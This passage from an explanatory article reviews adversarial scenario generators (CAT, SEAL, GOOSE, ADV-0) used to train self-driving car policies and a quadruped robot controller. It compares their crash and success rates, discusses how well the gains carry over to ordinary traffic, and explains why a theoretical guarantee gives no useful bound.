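| No adversary | 49.8 | 29.0 | 36.1 | 39.0 | 24.9 |
| GOOSE | 43.5 | 23.0 | 31.2 | 37.9 | 30.9 |
| CAT | 50.5 | 29.5 | 36.8 | 28.5 | 34.7 |
| CAT with crash data | 52.2 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 28.6 | 31.0 |
| SEAL | 54.5 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 31.3 | 28.9 |
| SEAL with crash data | 55.5 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 26.5 |

The headline average gain of 9.2 per cent over the original generators is relative. The success rate rose by 3.6 percentage points for CAT and 3.0 for SEAL. Most of the gain came from the altered scenarios. On ordinary recordings, CAT gained 1.7 points and SEAL 1.0. On dangerous ones, CAT gained 3.7 points and SEAL did not improve. The standard deviations across the four training runs were 3 to 11 points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

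Comparing with cars that trained without an adversary is more useful for judging whether the failures have a common cause. Training with SEAL raised success by 4.7 points on ordinary recordings and 7.5 on dangerous ones, which is some evidence that its adversary exposed faults that matter elsewhere. CAT raised success by less than one point on both kinds of recording, and GOOSE made the cars worse on both.

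CAT's cars crashed much less often than cars trained without an adversary but left the road much more often, so the adversarial training had largely replaced one kind of failure with another. A tester who counted only collisions would have considered the training a success.

Scenarios that caused more failures were not better for training. Averaged over all the cars, the success rate was 32.1 per cent in CAT's scenarios and 39.2 per cent in those of its crash-based version, but the milder version produced better drivers. *RiskStage* (2026) varied the share of adversarial scenarios in a car's extra training from none to all, and found that a higher share did not necessarily improve the car's driving.

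Even success on another generator's scenarios is only partly independent evidence, because CAT, SEAL and their crash-based versions all choose from paths proposed by a pre-trained traffic model. A car could learn patterns in that model's paths that real drivers don't follow. The unmodified recordings avoid this problem, but the other vehicles in them may not react to the tested car.

### An adversary that keeps up with the car

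*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, which trains the car and its adversary in alternation. The adversary's score is the negative of the car's total reward, which covers progress and comfort as well as safety. The adversary is also penalised for straying from a model of ordinary traffic. It can therefore succeed without causing a collision, for example by making the car stall at a junction.

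Simulating the car's response to every possible attack would take too long, so ADV-0 compares each proposed path with the car's recent drives and estimates how much reward the car would lose. The adversary then learns to prefer the more damaging of two paths. As the car improves, the comparisons change and the adversary has to look for new weaknesses.

The researchers tested cars trained in four ways and averaged the results over six learning algorithms, with five training runs each. The table shows the percentage of drives that ended in a crash.

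| Trained with | Recorded traffic | CAT's attacks | SAGE's attacks | Heuristic attacks | ADV-0's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 37.4 |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 33.1 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 33.2 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 28.9 |

Compared with training on recorded traffic only, training with ADV-0 reduced crashes by 23 per cent under ADV-0's own attacks, by 24 per cent in recorded traffic, and by 22 to 30 per cent under the other generators' attacks. These similar reductions suggest that the car had not just got used to one adversary, because it should then have improved much more on ADV-0's attacks than on the rest.

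The researchers also picked out dangerous or unusual situations from real recordings, such as ones where two vehicles came within 0.4 seconds of colliding. When the surrounding traffic could react, cars trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63 per cent of these situations, compared with 74 per cent for cars trained with heuristic attacks, 83 per cent for those trained with CAT and 90 per cent for those trained only on recorded traffic. A near miss here means a close approach without a collision, so a car could lower its rate by crashing. That probably doesn't explain the result, because the ADV-0 cars also kept a larger time margin on average. When the other vehicles could not react, cars trained with heuristic attacks had a slightly larger margin than the ADV-0 cars, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

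This is the best evidence from driving that an adversary can expose faults that also matter in ordinary traffic, but it doesn't identify any particular fault. Thousands of altered scenarios also give a car more varied practice, which might help even if none of the failures had anything in common with ordinary crashes. To test one strange failure, an engineer would have to repair that failure alone and then check ordinary cases where the suspected cause should operate.

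The paper also proves a guarantee for real traffic, on the assumption that real traffic stays close to the traffic model:

return in real traffic ≥ return against the adversary − (γ · V · √2 / (1 − γ)) · √D.

Here V is the highest value any situation can have for the car, γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less, and D is the average KL divergence between the adversary's behaviour and the traffic model. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the formula subtracts 14 times V, so it guarantees nothing useful, and the evidence for ADV-0 has to come from its experiments.

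### Repairs that carried over to other problems

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test on a real machine. They retrained their four-legged robot's controller in simulation, replacing random disturbances with the adversary's in 5 per cent of cases. They kept the share low because too many attacks can make a robot overly cautious. The robot quickly lost its balance on a slippery wet whiteboard and a soft mattress with the original controller, but stayed up with the retrained one. The adversary had never produced either surface, although it could push on the robot's feet, which the researchers included to imitate slipping.

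In ordinary use, the retrained robot followed speed commands about as accurately as before, with the average error changing by no more than 0.008 metres per second across four kinds of terrain. New adversaries failed to make it fall, even when they could falsify its tilt reading by up to 5 degrees. The researchers compared the retrained controller only with the original. They did not compare it with one given the same extra training without an adversary, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

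*Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated controllers trained against an adversary that pushed them. The controllers also coped better when the machine's mass changed, which had never happened in training, but the benefit varied from task to task. A repair that carries over to one unfamiliar problem may therefore not carry over to another.
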